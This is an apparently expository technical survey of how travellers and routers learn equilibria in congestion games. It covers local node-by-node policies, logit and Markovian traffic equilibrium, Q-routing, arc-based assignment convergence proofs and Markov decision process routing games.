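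These numbers are what the proofs guarantee, and experiments by Panageas and colleagues suggest that learning is much faster in practice. Learning is difficult partly because nobody coordinates the players. If a central authority sees everyone's results and tells everyone what to play, the algorithm of Cui and colleagues needs only about $nm^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds under semi-bandit feedback, which is 1,200 in this example. As written, though, the algorithm scores all of the roughly $10^{27}$ joint profiles in every round.

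### Approximate equilibria and the hardness result

These rates are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, but an exact equilibrium may require an exponentially small tolerance $\varepsilon$, so they don't conflict with the CLS-completeness of finding exact equilibria. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 32 if it contains $1/\varepsilon^5$, and by 64 if it contains $1/\varepsilon^6$.

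A bound on the number of rounds that grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$ is manageable for a tolerance of one minute per trip, but lowering the tolerance from 1 to $2^{-100}$ multiplies the bound by $2^{500}$. The hardness result makes it unlikely that any rule with polynomial-time updates can reach tolerance $\varepsilon$ on every network in a number of rounds polynomial in $n$, $m$ and the number of digits of $1/\varepsilon$.

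CongestEXP has a logarithmic dependence on the tolerance, but only for players who start near a strict equilibrium. Such players could find the exact equilibrium at once by rounding their strategies to the most likely path. Getting near a strict equilibrium is the hard part, and the theorem assumes the players have already done it. The margin $\kappa$ can also be exponentially small, which would make convergence slow even from a nearby start.

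The $1/\varepsilon^3$ of Michou and colleagues arises instead because the players see only random samples of the costs. In these symmetric games, the target is the minimum of a strongly convex function, and a computer that knew all the costs could approach it in a number of steps logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$. A player who sees only samples generally needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations to detect a difference of $\varepsilon$ between two noisy averages.

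## Choosing the next edge instead of the whole path

All the methods in the previous section draw a complete path before the player leaves. A player could instead pick the next edge on reaching each node. On the 30-stage chain, this replaces one choice among a billion paths with 30 choices between two links.

### Local moves and local policies

A local move is the choice of one outgoing edge at the player's current node. A local policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(e\mid v)$ to each edge $e$ leaving each node $v$. The player fixes these probabilities before the trip, so they do not depend on that day's traffic.

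At each node, a player chooses only among the outgoing edges. There are two on the chain and at most four on a street grid, however large the network is. A player with one destination stores one probability per edge, or 60 numbers on the 30-stage chain. A planner who models many destinations needs a separate policy for each, because the best exit from a junction depends on where the traveller is going. But travellers with the same destination can share a policy wherever they started. *DiLLSUE* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) uses this to store traffic by node and destination instead of separately for each origin-destination pair. On metropolitan networks, this cuts the memory needed from terabytes to hundreds of megabytes.

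Local policies split a strategy into small parts, which the player can store and adjust separately, but they do not reduce the number of strategies. A deterministic policy specifies one exit at each node, so the 30-stage chain has $2^{30}$ of them, one for each path. On the 10 by 10 grid with one-way streets, the player can go either east or north at 100 of the nodes, which gives $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic policies for only 184,756 paths. Most of these policies differ only at nodes the player never reaches.

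### Why local policies lose nothing on a DAG

If costs add up over edges and players randomise independently, every useful mixture of paths on a DAG has an equivalent local policy, so local policies are no worse than path strategies.

Take any mixed path strategy. Let $x_e$ be the probability that the player's path uses edge $e$, and $x_v$ the probability that it visits node $v$. Define the local policy

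$$\pi(e\mid v)=\frac{x_e}{x_v}$$

at every node with $x_v>0$, and choose any probabilities elsewhere.

Because the network has no cycles, we can check the nodes in an order where every edge leads forward. The player starts at the source with probability 1 under both strategies. If the player reaches node $v$ with probability $x_v$ under the policy, they use each outgoing edge $e$ with probability $x_v\cdot x_e/x_v=x_e$, the same as under the original strategy. A player can enter a node only once, so the probability of visiting the next node is the sum of the probabilities of its incoming edges, which already match. The two strategies therefore have the same edge flow.

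Under the other two conditions, equal edge flows mean equal expected costs for everyone, as the previous section explained, so replacing a path strategy with its local policy changes nobody's expected cost. Every local policy also produces some mixture of paths, so a player who changes strategy can reduce their expected cost by the same amount in both versions of the game. A profile in one version is therefore an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium exactly when its counterpart in the other is.

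The player may still take different trips under the local policy than under the original strategy. In a network from the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), suppose the player originally takes 1–2–3 half the time, and 1–2–5–3 and 1–4–2–3 a quarter of the time each. The local policy goes from node 1 to node 2 with probability 3/4, and from node 2 to node 3 with probability 3/4. The player uses each edge as often as before, but on one trip in 16 makes both detours and travels 1–4–2–5–3, a path the original strategy never uses.

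### Where the equivalence fails

In a network with cycles, a local policy can bring a player back to a node already visited. Another of the textbook's networks has links from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3, links in both directions between 2 and 3, and links from each of them to node 4. Suppose a player takes 1–2–3–4 or 1–3–2–4 with equal probability. At nodes 2 and 3, the matching local policy chooses each outgoing link with probability 1/2. The player uses each link as often as before on average, but returns to an earlier node on a quarter of trips, as in 1–2–3–2–4. The share of trips that use the link from 2 to 3 at least once falls from 1/2 to 3/8, because some trips use it more than once. If delays depend on the number of users, this can also change the other players' costs.

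Local policies also fall short when a cost depends on the whole trip. Suppose each upper link of the two-stage chain has a delay of 2, each lower link has a delay of 2.5, and the player must arrive within 4.75. A player who takes both upper links or both lower links with equal probability is late half the time. The local policy with the same edge flow is late only a quarter of the time, because half the time it takes one link of each kind and arrives in 4.5. Both strategies have an average delay of 4.5, but if there were a fine for lateness, the expected fine would be twice as high under the original strategy. A policy can reproduce the original strategy only if its second choice depends on the first.

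Players who coordinate their choices are the remaining exception. Suppose two players on the two-stage chain watch the same coin. On heads, A takes the upper links and B takes the lower ones, and on tails they swap. They never share a link, and each has an average cost of 3.5. If each player independently took the upper link with probability 1/2 in each stage, they would sometimes share an upper link, and the average cost would rise to 4. Local policies that depend on the coin would bring it back to 3.5.

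### The cost of the rest of the trip

A player can choose one edge at a time and still take the rest of the trip into account. On the chain, comparing only the next edges is enough, because both links of a stage end at the same node and the one with the lower cost is always the right choice. But suppose one route has an edge that costs 1 followed by one that costs 10, and another has edges that cost 3 and 2. A player who compares only the first edges takes the first route, with a total cost of 11, although the second route has a total cost of 5.

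The player needs the cost-to-go, which is the expected cost from a node to the destination. If $c_e$ is the player's expected cost on edge $e$, given the others' strategies, the lowest cost-to-go follows from a backward recursion:

$$J(d)=0,\qquad J(v)=\min_{e:\,v\to u}\big[c_e+J(u)\big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the cost-to-go of an edge. At the source it is $1+10=11$ for one edge and $3+2=5$ for the other, so the player picks the edge that costs 3. On a DAG, one backward pass computes the cost-to-go of every edge, and a player who always picks an edge with the lowest cost-to-go follows a shortest path. The player still chooses one edge at a time, but each choice accounts for the cost of the rest of the path.

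For a player who already has a policy and wants to know how well it does, an average replaces the minimum:

$$J_\pi(v)=\sum_{e:\,v\to u}\pi(e\mid v)\big[c_e+J_\pi(u)\big].$$

These values can mislead a player who changes the choice at only one node at a time. Suppose the middle node of the cheaper route has a second exit, which costs 20, and the player's policy would take it. That route then appears to cost 23, so the player stays on the route that costs 11. Changing only the choice at the source would raise the player's cost to 23, and changing only the exit at the middle node would leave it at 11, because the player never goes there. Changing both would lower it to 5. The recursion with the minimum avoids this problem because it finds the best exit from each later node, including nodes the player does not currently visit, before comparing the edges that lead there.

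### Logit choice at every node

Transport planners usually assume that travellers do not always find the lowest-cost route. In the logit model, a traveller takes a path of cost $C$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\theta C}$. If the sensitivity $\theta$ is zero, all paths are equally likely, and if it is very large, nearly everyone takes the lowest-cost path. The formula follows if travellers add an independent random error to each path's cost, drawn from a roughly bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and choose the path with the lowest total.

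The same probabilities can come from choices at nodes. Define a smoothed cost-to-go by $J_\theta(d)=0$ and

$$J_\theta(v)=-\frac1\theta\ln\sum_{e:\,v\to u}e^{-\theta\,[c_e+J_\theta(u)]},$$

and let the traveller leave $v$ by edge $e$ with probability

$$\pi(e\mid v)=e^{-\theta\,[c_e+J_\theta(u)-J_\theta(v)]}.$$

This is the backward sum from the previous section, rewritten with $Z(v)=e^{-\theta J_\theta(v)}$ and with current edge costs in place of running totals. The edge probabilities along a path therefore multiply to the logit probability of the whole path.

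Suppose there are three paths with costs 2, 3 and 2, and the first two share an edge that costs 1. After the shared edge, the traveller chooses between links that cost 1 and 2. With $\theta=1$, the smoothed cost-to-go at that fork is

$$-\ln(e^{-1}+e^{-2})\approx0.687.$$

At the source, the shared edge therefore counts as 1.687, compared with 2 for the separate path, and the traveller takes it with probability 0.578. At the fork, the traveller takes the better link with probability 0.731. The two paths through the shared edge therefore have probabilities $0.578\times0.731=0.422$ and $0.578\times0.269=0.155$, and the separate path has probability 0.422. Applying the logit formula to whole paths gives the same probabilities.

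The smoothing matters, as the same network shows:

| What the traveller compares at the source | Path 1 (cost 2) | Path 2 (cost 3) | Path 3 (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paths | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| Edges, with the smoothed cost-to-go | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| Edges, with the lowest cost-to-go | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.500 |
| Edges, by their own cost only | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.269 |

The smoothed value of 0.687 is below the ordinary minimum over the continuations, which is 1, because a traveller with random errors benefits from having two options. Using the ordinary minimum leaves out this benefit and sends too little traffic towards the fork, while comparing only the first edges sends too much.

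The two forms of logit agree only if travellers can combine every way of reaching a node with every way of continuing from it. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* shows this on the network with the trip 1–4–2–5–3. If every link has a cost of 1, $\theta=\ln2$ and travellers refuse trips of more than three links, logit over the remaining paths gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 used above. Travellers who reach node 2 directly then go straight on to node 3 with probability 2/3, while those who come through node 4 always do, so no single probability at node 2 can match both groups. Without the limit on trip length, the probability is 2/3 for everyone, and the two forms agree exactly.

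### From Dial's method to Markovian traffic equilibrium

Planners used this idea long before researchers applied it to learning in games. *A probabilistic multipath traffic assignment model which obviates path enumeration* (Dial, 1971) proposed a method for spreading traffic over a network according to the logit formula without listing paths. The method keeps only "efficient" paths, which never move away from the destination, so their links form a DAG.

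The textbook applies a version of the method to 2,368 vehicles, with $\theta=1$ and three paths that have costs 3, 3 and 4. A forward pass gives each node a weight, which is the sum of the weights its incoming links pass on. A link on a shortest path passes on the full weight of the node where it starts, while a link that makes the trip one unit longer passes on $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ of it. Two equally short routes meet at one node, giving it a weight of 2. The destination receives 2 from that side and 0.368 from the other. A backward pass divides the vehicles in the same proportions, into 2,000 and 368, then splits the 2,000 into two equal streams. The shares are again 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, since logit probabilities depend only on differences in cost.

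Dial's method takes link costs as given. In a congested network, these costs change with the traffic, so planners must repeat the calculation with updated costs. Oyama, Hara and Akamatsu (2020), in *Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Assignment based on Network Generalized Extreme Value Model*, explain why the repeated calculations may never converge. The set of efficient paths can change whenever the costs do, so each repetition may solve a slightly different problem. Fixing the set in advance restores convergence, but some paths then carry no traffic even after they become faster.

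Michael Bell in 1995 and Takashi Akamatsu in 1996 avoided this by allowing every route, including those with loops. Traffic then follows an absorbing Markov chain, a random walk that ends at the destination and whose next step depends only on the current node. Akamatsu's 1997 paper *Decomposition of Path Choice Entropy in General Transport Networks* shows that the logit equilibrium is the solution of an optimisation problem with only link variables.

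The difficulty had been the entropy, a measure of how widely travellers spread over the paths, which the usual formulation computes from every path's probability. When travellers choose at nodes, the logarithm of a path's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its local choices. Averaging over all paths gives

$$-\sum_p P(p)\ln P(p)=-\sum_{e:\,v\to u}x_e\ln\frac{x_e}{x_v}.$$

Here $P(p)$ is the probability of path $p$. On the 30-stage chain, the left side has a billion terms and the right side has 60. In the three-path example, both sides equal about 1.02.

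Baillon and Cominetti extended the approach in 2008. In *Markovian traffic equilibrium*, non-atomic travellers choose an edge at every node. The choice model can differ between nodes, with logit at one and strict cost minimisation at another. The travellers' choices determine the traffic on each edge, and the traffic determines the costs. At equilibrium, these costs lead to the same choices.

Baillon and Cominetti prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium. It is the solution of a convex program whose variables are the edge costs $t_e$. For $D$ units of traffic from source $s$ to one destination, the program minimises

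$$W(t)=\sum_e\int_{c_e(0)}^{t_e}c_e^{-1}(z)\,dz-D\,J_\theta(s),$$

where $c_e^{-1}(z)$ is the amount of traffic that makes edge $e$ cost $z$, and $J_\theta(s)$ is the cost-to-go computed from the costs $t$. A small rise in one edge's cost raises $J_\theta(s)$ by that rise times the probability $x_e$ of using the edge. The slope of $W$ in direction $t_e$ is therefore $c_e^{-1}(t_e)-D\,x_e$. It is zero when the traffic that would produce the cost equals the traffic that chooses the edge at that cost, which is the equilibrium condition.

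If each edge's cost strictly increases with its traffic, the integrals in $W$ are strictly convex. The cost-to-go is concave because it is a smoothed minimum of sums, so subtracting it keeps $W$ strictly convex, and $W$ has at most one minimum. On a DAG, a minimum also exists. The slope of $W$ with respect to an edge's cost is zero or negative at the empty-road cost, and zero or positive at the cost the edge would have if it carried all the traffic, so the minimum must lie between these limits.

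In one stage of the non-atomic chain, the lower link's cost is fixed at 2.5, so only the upper link's cost has to be calculated. With three units of traffic and $\theta=1$, the upper link carries 1.92 units at equilibrium and has a cost of 1.92. The other 1.08 units take the lower link at a cost of 2.5, because many travellers misjudge the two links. With $\theta=10$, the upper link carries 2.37 units, and as $\theta$ grows further, its load approaches the Wardrop equilibrium value of 2.5. Li and colleagues confirm this on Sioux Falls, a standard test network, where their computed logit equilibrium comes within 0.33 per cent of the Wardrop equilibrium.

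### Overlapping routes

Logit treats two nearly identical paths as if they were separate. Suppose two routes each have a cost of 2, and one of them splits just before the destination into two short links with a cost of 0.1 each. The three resulting paths have equal costs, so logit gives each a probability of 1/3 and predicts that two thirds of the travellers take the route with the split. Real travellers would hardly change their route because of a choice in the last few metres.

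This happens because the ratio between the probabilities of two paths depends only on their own costs, regardless of what other paths exist or how much they overlap. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Florian and Fox (1976), in *On the Probabilistic Origin of Dial's Multipath Traffic Assignment Model*, traced anomalies in Dial's method to this property. Logit at nodes has the same problem because it produces the same path probabilities.

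The objection applies to logit rather than to local choice. Oyama and colleagues use a network generalised extreme value model, which keeps the backward recursion but lets the sensitivity differ between nodes. If travellers in the example have a sensitivity of 1 at the source and 10 at the late split, the smoothed cost-to-go at the split is $0.1-\tfrac{1}{10}\ln2\approx0.03$, and the share taking the route with the split falls from 67 to 52 per cent. The planner must find suitable sensitivities but still does not need a list of paths.

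### Looping walks

Allowing loops lets planners use all routes without listing them, but it also assigns some traffic to routes that revisit nodes. In the textbook's network with links in both directions between nodes 2 and 3, let every link have cost 1 and let $\theta=\ln2$. The backward sum gives $Z(2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12Z(3)$ and $Z(3)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12Z(2)$, so both values are 1. Travellers at either node then take each outgoing link with probability 1/2, and a quarter of them visit some node twice.

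The sum over all walks may be infinite. On a large grid of two-way streets, each extra edge multiplies the number of possible walks by nearly four. If every street costs 1, each extra edge also multiplies a walk's weight by $e^{-\theta}$. The sum is therefore finite only if $4e^{-\theta}$ is below about 1, which requires a sensitivity $\theta$ above roughly 1.4. At lower sensitivities, the cost-to-go has no finite value.

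Planners can remove loops by restricting which links travellers may use. Li and colleagues test a filter that keeps a link only if it brings the traveller closer to the destination on empty roads. A single backward pass is then enough. But the filter may discard links that become useful in heavy traffic, and no loop-free set of links in the textbook's network contains both of the reasonable routes 1–2–3–4 and 1–3–2–4. There is also no fast way to exclude only the walks that loop. *A study on logit assignment which excludes all cyclic flows* (1998) gives a correct formula for doing so, but the formula again requires a list of paths.

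A different choice model can reduce the problem without removing links. Logit gives every exit a positive probability, so even unreasonable detours carry some traffic. In Yao and Zhang's (2026) *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*, the traveller chooses exit probabilities that minimise expected cost-to-go plus a convex penalty for concentrating on few exits. A penalty based on entropy gives logit, but some others allow probabilities of exactly zero.

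When two exits have costs-to-go $a\le b$ and the penalty is $\tfrac12(p_1^2+p_2^2)$, the traveller takes the exit with the lower cost-to-go with probability $\tfrac12(1+b-a)$, or always if $b-a\ge 1$. In the earlier example with trips that cost 5 and 11, nobody would take the trip that costs 11, whereas logit with $\theta=1$ would send one traveller in 400 that way.

Repeating the backward recursion on a network with cycles may never converge, even if a unique solution exists. Yao and Zhang prove that their method, which alternates between improving the policy and partly re-evaluating it, converges under their conditions. Their equilibrium also covers costs for which no convex program exists, such as when lorries delay cars more than cars delay lorries.

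### Travellers and routers

Communication networks also make decisions node by node, but there the node usually makes them. Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, introduced a method of this kind, called Q-routing, in 1993. Each node $x$ keeps an estimate $Q_x(d,y)$ of the time a packet needs to reach destination $d$ if $x$ sends it to neighbour $y$. When $x$ sends a packet, $y$ reports its own lowest estimate $t$ for the rest of the trip. If the packet waited for time $q$ and took time $s$ to reach $y$, then $x$ updates its estimate by

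$$Q_x(d,y)\leftarrow Q_x(d,y)+\eta\,\big[q+s+t-Q_x(d,y)\big].$$

With an estimate of 10, a wait of 3, a transmission time of 1, a report of 8 and $\eta=0.5$, the new estimate is 11. The node learns to estimate the remaining delivery time without a map and without waiting for the packet to arrive.

In simulations on an irregular grid of 36 nodes, Q-routing handled more traffic than fixed shortest paths because it sent some packets around two congested nodes in the centre. When traffic fell again, Q-routing did not return fully to the shortest paths, because a node updates only the estimate for the neighbour it uses. Boyan and Littman tried having each node query all its neighbours for their estimates before every decision. This worked very well in light traffic, but in heavy traffic most packets kept switching between two bottlenecks, and delays were longer than with the basic version.

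These results don't carry over directly to drivers. Each driver has their own local policy, so two drivers at the same junction with the same destination may use different policies. A router, however, chooses for every packet that passes through it. The players in the routers' game are therefore the nodes, and an equilibrium among them need not be an equilibrium among travellers.

The routers' objective matters too. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2001) gives all routers the same reward, the negative of the packets' trip times. Each router has one adjustable number for each pair of destination and outgoing link, and shifts its probabilities of choosing each link in the direction that raises the average reward.

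One test is a version of Braess's paradox with six packets. Before the extra connection opens, an even split gives each packet a cost of 83. Once it is open, packets that each minimise their own cost spread evenly over three routes, and each has a cost of 92. The even split would still give each packet a cost of 83, so routers with a common reward have no reason to use the extra connection, even though a selfish packet at the junction could lower its own cost by taking it.

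A shared reward also makes each router depend on what the others have learned. In a three-node network, Tao and colleagues found that router A at first avoided the shortest route to C, which runs through B, because B still sent half of the packets for C the wrong way. Router A switched to that route once B had learned. A driver who chooses one edge at a time makes the decisions at both nodes, but has the same reason to avoid the second node while still choosing poorly there.

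## Convergence when travellers learn which edge to take

On a DAG, local policies and path strategies have the same equilibria, but this does not tell us whether travellers who adjust their choices node by node will reach one. Chiu, Maheshwari and colleagues (2023), in *Arc-based Traffic Assignment*, prove a convergence theorem for non-atomic travellers who learn in this way, and they believe it is the first of its kind. ("Arc" is another word for edge.)

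### An acyclic copy of a two-way network

Travellers who make a logit choice at every node may go round in circles on two-way streets. Chiu and colleagues prevent this by building a larger acyclic graph in which the same junction can appear several times. They first draw every non-repeating route as a separate branch of a tree. They then merge copies of a junction that are the same number of edges from the start or the end of their routes, as long as this creates no cycle. Finally, they merge copies of a street that now join the same two nodes.

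In their example, a network with nine edges becomes a tree with 33, and merging reduces this to 12. For the 30-stage chain, the tree has over two billion edges, and merging them gives back the original 60.

The merging rule of Chiu and colleagues can add routes, although they state that merging neither adds nor removes any. Suppose two-way streets join every pair of the junctions o, a, b, c and d. The routes o–a–c–b–d and o–b–c–a–d both reach c after two edges and have two left, so the rule allows merging the two copies of c. A traveller can then take o–a–c–a–d, a new route that visits a twice.

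Excluding all such routes can take exponentially many copies. If two travellers reach c after visiting different sets of junctions, one has visited some junction x that the other has not. Only the second may still go from c to x and on to the destination, so they need separate copies of c. With 20 junctions between origin and destination and a street between every pair, c needs a copy for every subset of the other 19, or 524,288 copies.

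Learning one edge at a time therefore avoids the exponential number of routes only on some networks. An acyclic road network needs no copying. On a two-way network, drawing the tree requires listing every route, and the 10 by 10 grid has more than $10^{24}$. A planner who allows some routes with loops can avoid the list by giving each junction one copy for each number of edges travelled so far. The grid then needs at most 52,800 edges, and the convergence theorem still applies because it holds on any acyclic graph.

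### A function with one minimum

In equilibrium, travellers at every node of the acyclic graph split according to the logit formula, using the smoothed cost-to-go from the previous section. The cost of a street depends on the total traffic over all its copies. Let $f_e$ be the traffic on copy $e$, $f_v$ the traffic through node $v$, and $f_r$ the total traffic on street $r$. The equilibrium is the only minimum of

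$$F(f)=\sum_{r}\int_0^{f_r}c_r(u)\,du+\frac1\theta\sum_{v\ne d}\;\sum_{e\text{ out of }v}f_e\ln\frac{f_e}{f_v}.$$

The first part is the non-atomic version of Rosenthal's potential, and the second rewards travellers for spreading out.

The first part of $F$ stays the same when travellers move from one copy of a street to another, so it alone would not determine the traffic on each copy. The second part does, because at each node it is flat only if the traffic on all outgoing edges grows or shrinks in the same proportion. This cannot happen at the origin, where the total leaving is fixed. The traffic reaching the next nodes is then fixed too, and the same argument applies to them. $F$ is therefore strictly convex.

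### The learning rule

After each round, some of the travellers at each node reconsider, and the rest repeat their last choice. Those who reconsider take the outgoing edge that seems to have the lowest cost-to-go, with the random errors of the logit model. If $L_n(e\mid v)$ is the logit probability calculated from the costs in round $n$, then

$$\pi_{n+1}(e\mid v)=\pi_n(e\mid v)+\eta\,K_v\,\big[L_n(e\mid v)-\pi_n(e\mid v)\big].$$

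Here $K_v$ is a fixed speed for each node, and $\eta$ is a random step size with mean $\mu$, drawn separately for each node and round. Suppose three units of traffic use one stage of the chain, split equally between the upper and lower links. The upper link then costs 1.5 and the lower link costs 2.5, so with $\theta=1$ the logit probability of the upper link is 0.731. If a tenth of the travellers reconsider, the upper link's share rises from 50 to 52.3 per cent.

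Chiu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the expected squared distance between the travellers' edge probabilities and the equilibrium is at most a constant times $\mu$.

The proof starts with the continuous process that the rule approaches as its steps shrink. $F$ decreases along this process, so it is a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system settles. The rate of change of $F$ is a sum with one term per node, and each term compares the slope of the entropy part at the current split with its slope at the logit split. Convexity makes every term zero or negative, and all the terms are zero only at equilibrium.

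The second half of the proof uses stochastic approximation, which treats a random step-by-step rule as a noisy version of a continuous process. This theory requires that the noise is bounded and that small changes in traffic cause only proportionally small changes in the response. To show this, Chiu and colleagues derive a positive lower limit on the traffic on every edge. Such a limit exists under logit because logit gives every exit a positive probability.

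They then simulated the rule on the nine-edge network, with one unit of traffic, costs that rise linearly with load, $\theta=10$ and step sizes drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The traffic fluctuated at first and settled near equilibrium after about 100 rounds. It could hardly have settled much faster, since about 5 per cent of travellers reconsider in each round, and at that rate the influence of the starting choices takes 100 rounds to fall to 0.6 per cent.

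### Why later nodes have to adapt faster

The theorem also requires travellers to adjust much more slowly near the origin than near the destination. Chiu and colleagues justify this by saying that travellers far from the destination face more complicated decisions. The mathematical reason is that the cost-to-go assumes travellers at later nodes choose sensibly, and they may not have learned to do so yet.

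In the network from the previous section, one route costs 11 and another costs 3 as far as a middle node, where one exit costs 2 and the other 20. Suppose a tenth of the traffic goes to the middle node, all of it takes the exit that costs 20, and travellers who reconsider nearly always choose the best edge. The average cost is 12.2. The cost-to-go through the middle node is only 5, so travellers at the source start to move there. If a tenth of the travellers at each node reconsider, the average cost rises to 12.9, because more people reach the middle node while most there still take the bad exit. If everyone at the middle node reconsiders at once, but still only a tenth at the source, the average falls to 9.9. With fixed costs and a large $\theta$, $F$ is almost the same as the average cost, so $F$ can rise unless travellers at the middle node adapt fast enough.

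In the proof, a node $v$ must satisfy

$$K_v>\frac{D}{f_{\min}}\,\max_u K_u,$$

where $D$ is the total traffic, $f_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the traffic on any edge during learning, and $u$ runs over the nodes with an edge into $v$. This condition brings back an exponential cost. In each stage of the chain, one of the two links carries at most half the traffic, so each node must be more than twice as fast as the one before it. Over 30 stages, the last node must be at least 537 million times as fast as the first. No more than all the travellers at the last node can reconsider in a round, so at the first node fewer than one in 537 million may do so.

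The chain does not need this condition, because both links of a stage lead to the same node, so the choices in one stage never change how much traffic reaches the next. The simulated network also converged with the same speed at every node. The condition is therefore sufficient, but some networks converge without it, and Chiu and colleagues do not say how much of it is needed in general. The condition also becomes harder to satisfy as travellers become more accurate, because the lower limit on traffic in the proof shrinks exponentially as $\theta$ grows.

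### How close play gets, and what travellers must see

The theorem guarantees only that play ends up in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but on one stage of the chain play converges to the equilibrium. The random step size multiplies the gap between the current choices and the logit choices, and this gap is zero at equilibrium. With $\theta=1$, each round near equilibrium multiplies the distance to it by about $1-1.69\,\eta$. If $\eta$ varies between 0 and 0.1, the distance shrinks by up to 17 per cent per round.

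The convergence relies on a continuum of travellers, whose individual errors average out exactly. With 18 or 200 drivers, random choices would keep changing the loads. The limit is the logit equilibrium, which is close to the Wardrop equilibrium only if $\theta$ is large.

The rule requires each traveller to observe, after every round, a noisy cost-to-go for every edge in the network, including edges they did not use. A navigation service could supply these numbers, but a driver with semi-bandit feedback could not work them out. Chiu and colleagues leave the case where travellers learn from their own routes to future work.

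Chiu, Maheshwari and colleagues (2023) keep the requirement in their follow-up on tolls, *Dynamic Tolling in Arc-based Traffic Assignment Models*. The toll on each street moves slowly towards the delay that one more traveller would cause everyone else. On the upper link of the chain, this delay equals the load. For travellers without random errors, the toll would lower that link's load from 2.5 to 1.25 and the total delay per stage from 7.5 to 5.9. If $\gamma$ is the step size of the tolls, the expected squared distance from the optimal choices and tolls is eventually of order $\mu+\gamma/\mu$, so tolls have to change much more slowly than travellers' choices. The proof assumes that delays rise linearly with load.

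### Local detours with slow path preferences

*Stability Analysis of Transportation Networks with Multiscale Driver Decisions* (Como, Savla and colleagues, 2011) presents an earlier model that also needs two speeds, but separates learning from local choice. Drivers have preferences among whole paths, which they revise slowly as they hear about delays across the network. At each junction they mostly follow these preferences, but they avoid an exit that is busier than the preferences would lead them to expect.

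For example, suppose the expected traffic, based on drivers' preferences, is 0.5 units on each of two exits, but drivers see 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. In one version of the model, the weight of an exit is its expected traffic times $e^{-\gamma\,(\text{seen}-\text{expected})}$, where $\gamma$ now measures how strongly drivers react. With $\gamma=5$, only 27 per cent of arriving drivers take the busier exit.

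Como and colleagues prove that traffic on an acyclic network ends up close to a Wardrop equilibrium if drivers revise their preferences slowly enough and make small enough errors. The detours fade once traffic matches the preferences, so they do not prevent this. The proof first treats the preferences as fixed while the traffic settles, then treats the traffic as settled while the preferences change.

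The preferences are still a list with one entry per path, so the 30-stage chain needs a billion entries. This seems avoidable if drivers revise their preferences by a logit formula. The detour rule above uses only the traffic that the preferences imply on each edge. These edge flows move towards the edge flows of the logit choice, which the backward sum computes without listing the paths. It would then be enough to track the flow on each of the sixty edges.

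### Moves with uncertain results

Daniel Calderone and Shankar Sastry applied local policies to a wider class of problems in *Markov decision process routing games* (2017). In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. In an ordinary road network, the state is the node where the driver is, and the chosen edge determines the next node with certainty. In Calderone and Sastry's games, a move may have several possible results.

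*Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019) models ride-hailing drivers in Seattle as players in such a game. Every 15 minutes, a driver either waits for a passenger or heads for a neighbouring district. A passenger may want to go to any adjacent district or stay in the same one. A driver who heads for a neighbouring district gets there with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks up a passenger who is going elsewhere. The more drivers wait in a district, the less each earns by waiting.

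At equilibrium, drivers use only actions with the highest Q-value, which is the expected reward now plus the reward from the best choices afterwards. If the reward of each action strictly decreases as more drivers choose it, the equilibrium is unique and maximises a concave potential, the sum of the integrals of the reward functions.

Li and colleagues compute the equilibrium with the Frank–Wolfe method and interpret the steps as learning. In round $k$, a share $2/(k+1)$ of the drivers works out the best policy for the last round's rewards and switches to it, while the others keep their policies. The resulting distribution of drivers over states and actions is a weighted average of the old distribution and the one the new policy would produce. The potential is concave in this distribution, so play converges to equilibrium by the standard Frank–Wolfe proof. Drivers need the latest reward for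 every action in every district, but they do not need to know the reward functions.

The later *Congestion-Aware Path Coordination Game With Markov Decision Process Dynamics* (Li, Calderone and Acikmese, 2023) models individual players, such as robotic taxis, who may each move through the shared network differently.

### Why averaging node probabilities fails

Li and colleagues average flows. The proofs for path strategies do not automatically apply if learners instead average or adjust the probabilities at nodes, because a player's expected cost is linear in their edge flow but not in their node probabilities.

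The network with the middle node shows the difference. Let $x$ be the probability of going to the middle node and $y$ the probability of taking the exit that costs 20 there. The expected cost is

$$11(1-x)+x\,\big[3+2(1-y)+20y\big]=11+x\,(18y-6).$$

The product $xy$ appears because the second choice affects a player's cost only after the player has made the first. A player who alternates between $x=1,\,y=0$ and $x=0,\,y=1$ has costs of 5 and 11, which average 8, and the average edge flow also has a cost of 8. But the average node probabilities are $x=y=\tfrac12$, and their expected cost is 12.5, which is worse than either policy. The theorems of Blum and colleagues and of Krichene and colleagues rely on averages of flows, so they do not cover an average of node probabilities.

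### A node that nobody reaches

Learners who adjust each node separately can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. In the same network, this happens at $x=0,\,y=1$. As in the previous section, the cost there is 11 and no change at a single node lowers it, but changing both choices would lower it to 5. The slope of the expected cost with respect to $y$ is $18x$, which is zero at this point.

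A player doesn't have to start at this point to get stuck. With very small steps, gradient descent on the two probabilities follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=6-18y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-18x,$$

as long as both stay between 0 and 1. Along any such path, $x^2-(y-\tfrac13)^2$ stays constant. If $x$ is smaller than $y-\tfrac13$ at the start, $x$ therefore reaches zero while $y$ is still above one third, and learning stops. For example, a player who starts at $x=0.3,\,y=0.8$ ends at $x=0,\,y\approx0.69$. By then the middle route has an expected cost of 17.4, so the player stays on the route that costs 11. If we draw both starting probabilities uniformly at random, this happens in 22 per cent of cases. Gradient descent on edge flows always finds the path that costs 5, because the cost is linear in the flow.

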